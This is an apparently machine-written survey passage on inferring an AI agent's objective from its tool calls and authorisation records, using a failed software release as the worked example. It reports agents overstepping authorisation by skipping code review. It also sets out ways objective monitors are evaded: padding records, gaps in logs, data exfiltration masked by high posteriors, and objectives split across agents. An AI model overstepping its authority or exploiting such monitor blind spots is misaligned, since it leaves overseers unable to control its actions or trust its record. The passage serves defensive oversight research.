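# Inferring an AI agent's emerging objective from its actions and specifying it for authorisation decisions

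## Why checking each action is not enough

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to read files, run code, send messages or change server settings. Computer security has long controlled such actions through authorisation, in which a separate component compares each request with a policy and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. This is less reliable for agents because they choose their own steps, and the policy may permit every step even though the steps together produce a result that nobody approved. To prevent that, someone has to specify the outcome the agent may bring about, and an observer has to estimate from the agent's behaviour which outcome it is pursuing.

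### Decisions about single actions

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard published by the OpenID Foundation, defines the usual form of an authorisation decision. A request has four parts: the subject (the user or machine asking for access), the action (the type of access), the resource (the target) and an optional context (circumstances such as the time of day). For example, a request might be for alice@example.com to read account 123. The reply is a Boolean value, where true allows the request and false forbids it. The reply can also include extra information, such as a reason or a demand for stronger proof of identity, but the decision is still either true or false. The OpenID Foundation says the field has long treated authorisation as a single allow-or-deny decision.

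Many authorisation systems are also stateless, as Gazitt and colleagues note. They keep no memory of earlier requests, so the caller must send every fact the policy needs with each request. A caller may bundle several requests into one message, but the requests remain independent and the system may evaluate them in parallel. Statelessness is useful because anyone can replay a decision from the request alone, and many copies of the deciding component can run side by side without sharing a history.

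Controls for agents have adopted the same form. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request against stored policies. The Model Context Protocol is a common interface between agents and tools. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), a draft standard, maps its tool calls onto the four-part request above, so that a server can check each call before the tool runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls such per-action authorisation the dominant safeguard for agents built on language models, but objects to its assumption that approving every step amounts to approving the whole sequence.

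Developers have begun to make the same complaint. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), many safety controls block disallowed actions and ask the user about sensitive ones, but this is no longer enough for models that work on their own for hours or days. The company wants safeguards to also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

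### The failed release

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that has to repair a failed software release. The *principal*, the person or organisation whose authority the agent exercises, is the company that runs the service. (Security standards often use the word for whoever makes the request, which here would be the agent.) The company wants any new code reviewed before it reaches users.

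An *action* is one operation the agent asks to perform on the outside world, such as a tool call with its arguments. Three actions are open to the agent:

- select(unreviewed) picks a version of the code that nobody has reviewed yet;
- record(review) enters the completed review;
- route(production) sends live traffic to whichever code is selected.

To compute with Zhu and Wang's case, we let the agent also roll back to the last reviewed release, and we give every option a cost. The three actions above cost one unit each, and a rollback costs three. We also assume that the new code works, so production responds once traffic reaches it.

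| Way to repair the release | Actions, in order | Cost | Production runs reviewed code | Production responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed path | select(unreviewed), record(review), route(production) | 3 | yes | yes |
| Rollback | rollback | 3 | yes | yes |
| Review skipped | select(unreviewed), route(production) | 2 | no | yes |

The *objective* of a sequence of actions is the outcome it is directed at. The term doesn't imply that the agent has wishes or awareness. Objective A is that production runs reviewed code, and objective B is that production responds, whatever code it runs. B is easier to satisfy because every way of achieving A in the table also achieves B, and B can also be achieved in an easier way that doesn't achieve A. In Zhu and Wang's version, the agent arrives at B while replanning, when it replaces its task's completion condition with "production responds" and drops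 the review.

The *stated objective* is what the user's request says, while the *authorised objective* is the objective, with its limits, that someone entitled to do so has approved. Suppose the request was "fix the failed release". That fits A and B equally well, so an agent that skipped the review could reasonably claim to have followed the request, even though the company authorised only A. What the agent is actually pursuing may differ from both, and an outsider can only estimate it. This estimate, the *inferred objective*, is based on the *record*, which is the observed sequence of actions. A record is complete if it includes every action the agent took; otherwise it has gaps. Here a complete record containing only select(unreviewed) gives the observer little evidence of the agent's objective, because the reviewed path and the shortcut both begin with that action.

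A *per-action check* is an authorisation decision that takes only the next action into account. When the agent asks to perform route(production), the check receives the same input on the reviewed path as on the shortcut, so it must return the same answer. If route(production) is on its list of permitted actions, the check lets unreviewed code go live. If not, the agent can never deploy a repair, even a reviewed one. Zhu and Wang prove more generally that, for some policies about sequences, no control that depends only on the current action and a fixed list can stop every forbidden sequence and still allow every safe one. A contract that specifies permitted sequences can distinguish the reviewed path from the shortcut.

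Waiting to inspect the result does not help much either, because by then users are already on the unreviewed code. Checking only which actions have occurred is also not enough, because an agent that selects the code, routes traffic and then records the review has performed the same three actions as on the reviewed path, but production ran unreviewed code in the meantime.

A flag in the standard request's context field would work for this release. The caller would put "review recorded: yes" or "no" in the field, and the policy would require "yes" before any routing. But the decision would then depend on a one-bit summary of the record, and an engineer could choose the right bit only because the danger was known beforehand. An agent that makes up its own plan can combine actions in ways for which nobody prepared a flag. This difficulty is older than language models. As Zhu and Wang point out,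 research on history-based access control had already established that the same operation may call for different decisions after different histories.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls a violation either local or cumulative. A monitor can recognise a local violation by reading only the call the agent wants to make, for example when the agent tries to send money to someone the policy forbids it to pay. To recognise a cumulative violation, the monitor must also know what happened earlier in the run. Releasing unreviewed code to users is a cumulative violation. If an agent aimed for that outcome, it would be a *composite objective*, one that the agent reaches only through several actions or sub-goals together, none of which reveals it alone. Selecting new code and routing traffic don't individually reveal this objective because they are normal ways to begin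 and finish a repair.

Such failures do not require an attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 648 samples in seven domains. Each sample pairs a compliant way to finish the task with a tempting unauthorised shortcut, much like the release with its two-unit route. The paper reports that agents can overstep their authorisation simply by pursuing what the user wanted. For 86.18% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so in most cases the task did not force the agent to take the shortcut.

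Pandey and colleagues tested how much a better check helps. They ran an agent built on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on a calendar task in which the user had consented to only a limited total amount of disclosure. Each disclosure passed its own check, but without any further guard the agent exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60, a difference well within chance. A guard that kept a running total reduced the number to zero and blocked none of the 60 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any guard. The experiment covers a single task, so it is weak evidence of how often agents overstep in general. It does show that the model's behaviour caused the failures and that the checks on individual actions missed them because they did not track earlier disclosures. Tracking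 a whole run is not always enough either, since Pandey and colleagues prove that some violations escape every check on a single run unless the check also raises false alarms.

### Two questions about an objective

A monitor with the whole record in hand still needs to know what to ask of it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, separate two questions that are easy to run together. *Task alignment* concerns whether the agent is pursuing an authorised objective. *Action alignment* concerns whether a particular action serves that objective. (Their framework has two further properties, which deal with who issued an instruction and where information may flow.)

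In the running example, a user asks a cooking assistant to find a recipe and order the ingredients. Without being told to, the assistant also adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a certain pan. The task has grown from buying ingredients to buying equipment, so task alignment fails. In another case, the user asks only for recipe suggestions, and the assistant turns on the device's microphone in case people in the room mention useful ingredients. The run as a whole is still about recipes, so task alignment holds, but turning on the microphone fails action alignment because a request for recipes does not authorise eavesdropping.

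Siu and colleagues express the two questions with three functions. Let $p$ be the user's prompt, $a_t$ the action proposed at step $t$, and $Tr_{t-1}$ the trajectory so far, which is the record plus what the environment returned after each action.

- $H_p(p) = o_0$ extracts an objective $o_0$ from the prompt.
- $H_{Tr}(Tr_{t-1}, o_0)$ returns 1 if the trajectory is consistent with pursuing $o_0$, and 0 otherwise.
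- $H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0)$ returns 1 if the proposed action, given that trajectory, serves $o_0$, and 0 otherwise.

Task alignment requires that $o_0$ be one of the objectives the agent may pursue and that $H_{Tr} = 1$. Action alignment requires that $H_a = 1$.

The first function already causes difficulty for the failed release. It takes the objective from the prompt, which means that the framework starts from the stated objective and accepts it as authorised unless it falls outside the permitted set. "Fix the failed release" might well yield B, and there is nothing about getting a server to respond that would put B outside any reasonable set. So the principal has to supply A separately. With $o_0 = A$, the other two functions behave as follows when the agent asks for route(production):

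| Trajectory so far | $H_{Tr}$ | $H_a$ for route(production) |
|---|---|---|
| select(unreviewed), record(review) | 1 | 1 |
| select(unreviewed) | 1 | 0 |

The trajectory so far is harmless in both rows, and $H_{Tr}$ would drop to 0 only one step later, after the traffic had already moved. $H_a$ therefore has to stop the action in time, and it can do so because the trajectory is one of its arguments. Without that argument, $H_a$ would be a per-action check, which cannot distinguish the rows.

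Siu and colleagues present the three functions as ideal specifications, not working detectors. Like the idealised components that cryptographers use to analyse protocols, they define what information a perfect check would need, whether or not anyone can build one. Real systems substitute formal rules or a second language model acting as judge, and these substitutes can make the agent less useful. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hostile text can divert an agent from its task. A detector that they count as a rough approximation of $H_a$ cut the success of targeted attacks by 86%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 69.0% to 41.5%. Those figures cover only diversion by an outsider. There is no reason to expect the same detector to do as well when an agent arrives at a shortcut through its own reasoning, because there is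 then no hostile text to find.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect $H_a$ can approve actions that together cause harm. In their example, an agent copies a sensitive file into a code repository and much later opens the repository's permissions to every user on the system. Each step may serve the task, so $H_a$ returns 1 both times, and the file is exposed. $H_a$ checks whether an action contributes to the objective but doesn't track how changes to the environment add up. The 0 in the table above therefore depends on a strict reading of "serves". Routing traffic normally contributes to a repair, and it counts against A here only because of the state the earlier action left the system in.

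Two versions of the framework also differ on which objective an action should serve. The functions above measure the action against the authorised objective, $o_0$. In a later paper, *Position*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) measure it against whatever objective the agent is currently pursuing. If the agent has taken up B, routing unreviewed code passes their test because it serves B. The fault then lies in task alignment alone, and they say the pass carries no security weight. The earlier definition is more convenient for a gate that must allow or block each action, since it needs only the authorised objective. The later one is better for diagnosis. An agent that still pursues A but overlooked the review needs a reminder, whereas one that has settled on B may look for another way around once the gate blocks the action. Telling these cases apart requires modelling the agent's intent, which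 Siu and colleagues describe as an inference problem and link to plan recognition, the study of how to infer a goal from observed actions.

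## Estimating an agent's objective from its actions

Plan recognition starts from some of an agent's actions and searches for the goal behind them, the reverse of planning, which starts from a goal and searches for actions that reach it. The subject goes back to the 1970s, and *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes early uses in dialogue systems that had to work out what their users wanted. *Goal recognition* is the special case in which the observer infers only the goal, not the steps still to come.

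A goal recogniser needs a record of the agent's actions, a list of candidate objectives and a description of how an agent with each objective would behave. It returns a *posterior*, the probability of each candidate given the record.

### From logs to actions

An agent's raw log has to be translated into the vocabulary of the plans before the recogniser can compare the two. Repairing a release might leave hundreds of log lines, including a checkout of some version of the code, a dozen health checks, a request that timed out, its retry and a change to a load balancer. The recogniser needs these as select(unreviewed) and route(production). Albrecht and Stone treat identifying actions from raw data as a separate research field, activity recognition, and they assume in their survey that the observer already has some way of doing it. Agents that call tools are easier to observe than people or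 robots because each call arrives with a name and arguments, but one shell command can bundle several operations, and two different tools can have the same effect.

Hong (2001), in *Goal Recognition through Goal Graph Analysis*, used logs of UNIX commands, which are similar to what many agents produce today. He described each command by its preconditions and effects, and ignored commands that failed to execute. If a user types "cd papers" and then "ls", almost any goal involving a file in that directory is still possible. If the user then types "rm oldpaper.tex", the goal of deleting that file explains all three commands. Ignoring failed commands suits a program that gives advice on software, one of the uses Hong intended. A security monitor has reason to keep them, because a refused attempt to route traffic changes nothing in production but is still evidence of what the agent was trying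 to do.

Where the log consists of clicks and screens, a language model can reduce it to summaries. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) summarises each interaction separately, then passes the summaries to a second, fine-tuned model that extracts the user's intent. The paper reports that small models using this method can outperform large models that don't. However, the summaries can also introduce errors that a monitor doesn't notice. For example, describing the load balancer change as "completed the deployment" prejudges whether the agent took the reviewed path or the shortcut.

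### Choosing the candidates

A recogniser can return only objectives that are on its list. The oldest way to draw up the list is for an expert to write a *plan library*, which records each objective with the known ways of reaching it. For the failed release, the library could be the three rows of the table in the first section. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) says that recognisers that use libraries are fast and accurate, but that writing the libraries takes a lot of work and expertise. Hong adds that these recognisers cannot recognise a type of plan that nobody entered. This is a serious weakness when agents make up their own plans.

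A *planning model* instead describes the environment by listing the facts that can hold, those that hold at the start, and each action's preconditions, effects and cost. In the release, route(production) requires a selected version of the code, and its effect is that production runs that version. A planning program can then work out how an agent would reach any given goal, so the observer has to list only the goals, not the plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2016) show in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* how to translate a library into a planning model, even when the library's entries refer to one another in a circle.

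Planning models are especially useful for composite objectives. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner note that a plan for two goals is not always a combination of a plan for each, which makes joint plans hard to handle with a library of plans. With a planning model, the observer can add the combined goal as another candidate. One of their test problems was a hacker who might break into servers, vandalise them, steal information, or do up to three of these things on three different machines. There were 15 candidates on average. When the observer saw only a tenth of the hacker's actions, the true objective was always among the top-ranked candidates, and on average 1.8 candidates shared the top rank.

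This approach requires someone to get the model right. Pereira notes that most recognisers assume a complete and correct model, and he develops methods for models in which some preconditions and effects are possible rather than certain. A company's model of its production systems is likely to be incomplete.

A language model can also read the request, the tool descriptions and the record, then propose candidate objectives in words, which could include some that no engineer foresaw. Cohen and colleagues' method, for instance, produces a description of the intent. The observer has to turn each proposal into a condition that a planner can test, such as "production responds", before the planner can calculate its cost. The inference can also become circular, because a model that has seen the record can tailor an objective to fit it. Such a candidate should start with a low probability, however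 well it explains the actions.

Whatever the source, the list of candidate objectives should include "none of these". Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) observe in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* that the standard definition of goal recognition assumes the true goal is among the candidates. Experimenters make sure of this in a benchmark, but nobody can do so for an agent that may have adopted an objective of its own.

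### Scoring candidates by cost

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, showed that an ordinary planner can score candidate goals. Their first method keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they occurred. In one of their examples, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". An observer sees it take T off A, take R off E and pick up T. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 moves, but only "tray" has a 14-move plan that includes those three moves, so the method keeps only "tray".

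The method keeps or rejects each candidate goal without estimating how likely it is, and it assumes the agent never wastes a move. In their 2010 paper, Ramírez and Geffner give an example where this earlier method fails. An agent takes a slightly roundabout path across a grid to one of six goals. Its steps don't match a shortest path to any goal, so the method rejects all six, including the one the agent reaches.

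Their remedy is to compare two costs for each candidate $G$. Let $O$ be the record, $c(G,O)$ the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that complies with the record, and $c(G,\bar O)$ the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that does not. They assume that the probability of complying falls exponentially with the first cost, in proportion to $\exp(-\beta\,c(G,O))$, and that the probability of not complying falls in the same way with the second. Since the two probabilities must add up to one, it follows that

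$$P(O\mid G)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\beta\,[\,c(G,O)-c(G,\bar O)\,]\big)}.$$

A candidate therefore gains support when acting as observed costs little more than the best alternative, and it gains still more when acting as observed is cheaper. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. Near zero, every candidate predicts the record about equally well, and with a large $\beta$ even a small detour counts heavily against a candidate. Bayes' rule then multiplies each likelihood by the candidate's prior probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

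$$P(G\mid O)\propto P(O\mid G)\,P(G).$$

After six steps on the grid, reaching goal A by the observed path costs about 3.2 units more than reaching it otherwise. For goal C the difference is only about 0.8, so C is more probable than A, but both remain possible. By the eleventh step, the agent's true goal, E, is the only likely one.

Comparing the observed actions with alternative plans affects the estimate even when the agent has made no detour. Suppose an agent's first move is up, with one goal directly above it and two others above it to the left and right. The move is on a shortest path to all three goals. But to take a shortest path to the goal directly above, the agent had to move up first, whereas it could have started towards either of the others with a sideways step. The move is therefore more likely if the agent is heading for the goal directly above, so that goal gets a higher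 posterior.

As Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge, the formula is a simplification. It compares only an optimal plan that fits the record with an optimal plan that doesn't, and ignores how many plans of each kind there are. If a goal has four equally good optimal plans and only one fits the record, the formula gives the record a probability of one half, although one in four would be more accurate. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the observer knows the initial state.

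In the 2010 tests, the method ran the planner twice for each candidate. On the block-stacking problem, with 20 possible words and a tenth of the actions visible, an optimal planner always ranked the true word among its top candidates, but about six words tied for first. With half the actions visible, about two words tied. The optimal planner took about 20 minutes or more per problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but it never ranked the true word first with a tenth of the actions visible. Errors in the plan costs lead directly to errors in the posterior.

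### The estimate for the failed release

The calculation for the release has two candidates, A (production runs reviewed code) and B (production responds, whatever code it runs). We set $\beta = 1$ and give A a prior of 0.9 and B a prior of 0.1. Ramírez and Geffner's method lets a plan comply with the record even if it contains further actions in between, because some actions may have gone unobserved. The record here is complete, so a plan complies only if it begins with exactly the recorded actions. (Records with gaps need separate treatment.)

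After select(unreviewed), finishing A takes at least 3 units in total, by the reviewed path. The best alternative, the rollback, also takes 3, so the difference is 0. For B, the shortcut takes 2 units and the best alternative takes 3, so the difference is −1.

Suppose the agent then routes traffic without a review. We assume a review recorded after the code goes live doesn't count. To reach A, the agent must now either roll back or start again with select(unreviewed), and either option adds 3 units. The total is 5, against 3 for the best alternative, a difference of +2. Nothing changes for B, because the agent has just taken the optimal route to it.

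| Record | Objective | $c(G,O)$ | $c(G,\bar O)$ | Difference | $P(O\mid G)$ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| select | A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| select | B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| select, route | A | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| select, route | B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Selecting the code barely changes the estimate because both paths include that action. Routing the traffic changes it a great deal, but A is still the likelier objective, even though the company forbids that step. This is because the observer initially considered A nine times as probable as B, and the record is only about six times as probable under B as under A. The formula allows for the possibility that an agent that wanted A made a mistake.

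The posterior therefore measures what the agent is probably aiming at, but not whether it has stayed within its authority, since unreviewed code is live in either case. A monitor that waited until B was more probable than A would have let the traffic through, so a gate needs either a rule about the action itself or a threshold for B well below one half.

The posteriors also depend on $\beta$ and the priors, which the observer cannot justify from the record. With $\beta = 2$, the posterior of B after routing is 0.84 instead of 0.41. With equal priors and $\beta = 1$, it is 0.86, and B is already ahead, at 0.59, after the harmless selection. An observer with equal priors would therefore suspect every agent that began a normal repair.

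Despite this, Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021) found in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* that almost no recogniser used informative priors in practice. Their method estimates priors by counting how often the agent pursued each goal in earlier episodes, then adds a small number of imaginary episodes for each goal so that none gets a probability of zero. With one imaginary episode per goal, eight past repairs that all aimed at A would give the priors used here, $(8+1)/(8+2) = 0.9$ for A and $(0+1)/(8+2) = 0.1$ for B.

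Priors helped most when few actions were visible. On block-stacking problems where the agent favoured one goal but also pursued others, priors raised Gusmão and colleagues' accuracy from 21.9% to 43.9% when a tenth of the actions were visible. But when every action was visible, priors lowered accuracy from 100% to 65.6%. Part of the drop probably occurred because a tie that included the true goal counted as correct, and the priors broke such ties. Still, a strong prior can override a complete record of actions, and if the agent's past behaviour was good, the prior would do so in the agent's favour.

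### Other ways to score the candidates

A monitor has to update its estimate after every action, which takes two planner runs per candidate each time. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant called Goal Mirroring that needs fewer runs. It replaces the best plan that departs from the record with the best plan overall, which is computed only once per candidate. For two candidates and a record of 20 actions, that means 42 planning problems instead of 80. However, Goal Mirroring is somewhat less sensitive. In the release, select(unreviewed) is the first step of one of the best plans for each objective, so Goal Mirroring leaves B at its prior of 0.10.

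The cognitive science paper *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) introduced *Bayesian inverse planning*, which scores each action in the state where it occurs instead of scoring the record as a whole. For each goal $G$, the observer computes the value $Q_G(a,s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The probability of the action is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q_G(a,s))$, and the observer multiplies these probabilities over the record. Ramírez and Geffner note that this requires values for all actions, states and goals, and a record without gaps.

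In the release, the value of an action is the negative of the cost of taking it and then finishing the task. Once the agent has selected the code, it can record the review, roll back or route traffic. If it is aiming at A, these cost 2, 3 and 4 units, so it would route traffic with a probability of 0.09. If it is aiming at B, they cost 2, 3 and 1 units, so the probability of routing is 0.67. Multiplying these by the probabilities for the first action, 0.50 for A and 0.73 for B, and keeping the same costs, priors and $\beta$, gives B a probability of 0.55, so B is now slightly ahead.

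This form of inverse planning allows for careless choices but assumes that the agent knows the value of each option. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their model agent plans with limited effort, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. The observer updates its estimate of both the goal and the plan after each action, and can infer a goal even from a plan that fails. This model is closer to how agents built on language models work, and it can represent an agent that aimed at A and did not think of the review until too late.

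Using *landmarks* avoids most of the planning. A landmark of a goal is something that every successful plan must include, such as a particular action. The method finds each goal's landmarks in advance and ranks the goals by the share of their landmarks that appear in the record. Gusmão and colleagues' 2021 paper turns that share into a likelihood that can be combined with a prior.

Counting landmarks falls short for the release. Because the agent can always roll back, no single action belongs to every plan for A or B, so there are no action landmarks to count. Without the rollback, A has three landmarks (select, record and route) and B has two (select and route). After the selection, the agent has completed 1/3 of A's landmarks and 1/2 of B's. After the routing, it has completed 2/3 of A's and all of B's. B's share is 1.5 times A's in both cases, so the posterior stays at 0.14. The version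 with probabilities ignores order and gives no weight to the skipped review.

| Method, with the same priors | B after select | B after select, route |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plans only (2009) | A and B both possible | only B possible |
| Cost difference (2010) | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Goal Mirroring | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Inverse planning | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Landmarks, no rollback available | 0.14 | 0.14 |

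Any of these methods may recognise the goal too late to help. Wilken and colleagues simulated a person in a flat who fetches and drinks two beers and then walks to the toilet. With four candidate goals, the cost-based methods did not rank the toilet above the shower until the second-to-last of 34 observed actions, when the person had almost arrived. The first 28 actions had no effect on the estimate, because drinking beer is not a precondition of anything the planner considered. Similarly, if an agent spent an hour reading about ways around code review, this would not affect the estimate unless a candidate goal's plan required the reading. Wilken and colleagues add a statistical model that learns associations between actions and goals from past behaviour, and they report much earlier recognition with small amounts of training data.

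### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model could infer an agent's goal from a prompt, without a planner. It might also draw on associations in its training text, like the one between beer and the toilet. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on four standard planning problems. Each prompt contained the planning model, the starting state, the candidate goals (about 14 on average) and between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan. The language model had to give every candidate a score, with the scores summing to one, then name the most likely candidates and explain its reasoning. It received no examples and no extra training.

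An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those named, so a model could score well by naming many goals. Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit by the number of goals named. The table compares the language models with a landmark method on all four problems.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Precision, 10% | Accuracy, all actions | Precision, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
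| Landmark method | 44.8% | 39.4% | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 27.6% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 14.9% | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 16.4% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 3.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published, matched the landmark method when given the whole plan. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments, did considerably worse. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence. Gusmão and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied on general knowledge of what people usually do in such settings. Qwen 3.5 often returned nothing or broke the required format, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it can infer goals.

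The simplest of the four problems has only two candidate goals and is the most like the release. GPT-4o was 100% accurate on it at every level of evidence. But with a tenth of the actions visible, its precision was 53% because it nearly always named both goals, which doesn't help a monitor that has to tell A from B.

The explanations were unreliable too. GPT-4o justified scores with facts that contradicted them and tended to favour the first candidate listed. GPT-5.4 sometimes narrowed the candidates to a few that included the right one, then chose a wrong one. The experiment may understate what these models can do, since they were told to give scores before reasoning and weren't told that some actions might be missing. But the plans contained no irrelevant actions, unlike the logs of a working agent.

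Results on messier data are no better. *GUIDE* (2026), a benchmark in which models watch recordings of people using software, found that several models chose the user's intent correctly more than 60% of the time, but their scores fell when they had to prefer the right answer consistently over every wrong one. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports that, for agents held out of training, its best variant ranked the true goal first in 36% of cases halfway along the agent's path and in 57% at the end.

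None of these studies tested whether a model can recognise that an AI agent has replaced its authorised objective with an easier one. For now, a language model seems better suited to proposing candidate objectives than to estimating their probabilities. The landmark method was also faster in Gusmão and colleagues' tests, averaging under five seconds per problem, while GPT-OSS on local hardware took between 26 and 201 seconds, depending on the problem.

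### Signs of a failing estimate

Because Bayes' rule makes the posteriors add up to one, some candidate always looks probable, even if none of them explains the record. Suppose the agent has one more action, export(customers), which copies customer data out of the system at a cost of one unit. It selects the code, records the review and then exports data three times. The exports serve neither A nor B. A plan for A that includes them costs 6 units instead of 3, and a plan for B costs 6 instead of 2. The likelihoods are only 0.05 for A and 0.02 for B, but Bayes' rule gives A a posterior of 0.96. The monitor would report near certainty that the agent was pursuing the authorised objective while it was copying out customer data.

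A monitor should therefore look at the likelihoods before they are rescaled. A low likelihood under every candidate means the agent is wasting a lot of effort, the planning model is wrong, or the true objective is missing from the list. Giving "none of these" a fixed likelihood builds this check into the posterior. If "none of these" takes 0.05 from A's prior and has a likelihood of 0.5 for any record, its posterior stays near 0.05 while the agent selects and reviews the code, then rises to 0.37 after the three exports. The 0.5 is a convention, and the monitor's operators would have to tune it on ordinary repairs.

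Hong's method includes a simpler check of the same kind, which accepts a goal only if more than half of the observed actions are relevant to it. In the export case, only two of the five actions serve A, so A fails. An agent could evade this rule by padding its record with useful work, but the rule requires no costs and no value for $\beta$.

Another warning sign is an action that should have been impossible. If the log shows traffic moving to a version that nobody selected, either the log is missing an action or the planning model is wrong, and any posterior computed from the log and the model is suspect. In Gusmão and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3.5 sometimes responded to such cases by labelling the sequence impossible and stopping. A monitor should report the inconsistency to an operator instead of dropping the case.

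The estimate is also worth running several times with small changes. If the leading candidate changes when $\beta$ goes from 1 to 2, as it does for the release, the ranking reflects the observer's assumptions as much as the agent's behaviour. With a language model, the observer can shuffle the list of candidates to expose a bias towards the first one, and can check whether the scores move at all as the record grows. GPT-4o would have failed the second check. Two objectives can call for the same actions, so if two candidates both fit well and stay tied through all these checks, the tie is not a fault in the estimate.

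## When the record does not settle the objective

An observer can't tell two candidate objectives apart if the agent would act the same way for either, or if the observer missed the actions that would have distinguished them. More careful scoring doesn't solve either problem, so it helps to know which one is the cause.

The most common cause is that the candidate objectives begin with the same actions. For example, select(unreviewed) does little to distinguish A (production runs reviewed code) from B (production merely responds). Waiting for more actions usually helps, but in the failed release the next action may be the harmful one.

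### A record with gaps

The earlier estimate for the release assumed a complete record. Suppose instead that the log sometimes omits actions, and it shows select(unreviewed) followed by route(production). Ramírez and Geffner's original rule applies because it allows for missing actions in between. The optimal complying plan for A is now the whole reviewed path, since the review may have happened without being logged. With the same scoring formula, priors and $\beta = 1$, the estimate changes as follows.

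| Record: select, route | Objective | $c(G,O)$ | $c(G,\bar O)$ | Difference | $P(O\mid G)$ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | A | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| complete | B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| with gaps | A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| with gaps | B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

B stays at 0.14, the same as after the selection alone. Both paths include routing, so the evidence against A in the complete record was the missing review. When reviews can be lost from the log, this rule gives a missing review no weight.

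That is too generous to the agent. The rule charges nothing for assuming that the log lost the one action that would clear it. An observer who knows how often the log loses a review can do better. Call that probability $q$. Either the agent recorded a review and the log lost it, or there was no review, so

$$P(O\mid G)\approx q\,P(\text{reviewed path}\mid G)+P(\text{shortcut}\mid G).$$

The scoring formula gives the reviewed path a likelihood of 0.50 under A and 0.27 under B, and the shortcut 0.12 under A and 0.73 under B.

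| Chance that the log loses a review | Posterior of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.15 |

The last figure is not quite 0.14 because the formula compares only the best plans. A log that loses one review in ten still provides most of the evidence a complete log would, so operators gain a lot by measuring the loss rate instead of treating every gap as an excuse. The calculation assumes that losses are accidental, but if the agent can switch off logging or alter the log, a gap at a moment convenient for the agent is itself evidence.

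### Mixed, divided and changing objectives

An agent may pursue two objectives at once. Suppose it can again copy customer data out of the system with export(customers), at a cost of one unit, and its full record is select, record, export, route. Let C be the objective that a copy of the data exists outside the system. The observer gives A alone a prior of 0.90, C alone 0.05, and A and C together 0.05. The observed actions cost one unit more than necessary for A, three units more than necessary for C, and nothing extra for the pair. The likelihoods are therefore 0.27, 0.05 and 0.50, and the posterior of the pair rises only to 0.09. A alone stays at 0.90, so the observer mistakes the theft of customer data for one wasted step. Listing every combination also takes much more computation as objectives are added, since ten objectives have 1,023 combinations.

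Dividing the work between agents hides an objective even better. If one agent selects the code and another routes the traffic, each agent's record contains a single ordinary action. An observer who merges the records can see that unreviewed code went live, but can't tell whether anyone intended it. The second agent may have believed the first had obtained the review.

The objective may also change during the task. In Zhu and Wang's version of the release, the agent adopts B only while replanning, so no single objective explains the whole record. Bayesian inverse planning, which scores each action separately, gives the two actions a likelihood of 0.49 if the agent aimed at B from the start. If it selected the code to pursue A and then switched to B, the likelihood is 0.50 × 0.67, or 0.33. The actions are therefore weak evidence of whether the agent planned the shortcut from the start or adopted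 it while replanning.

### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

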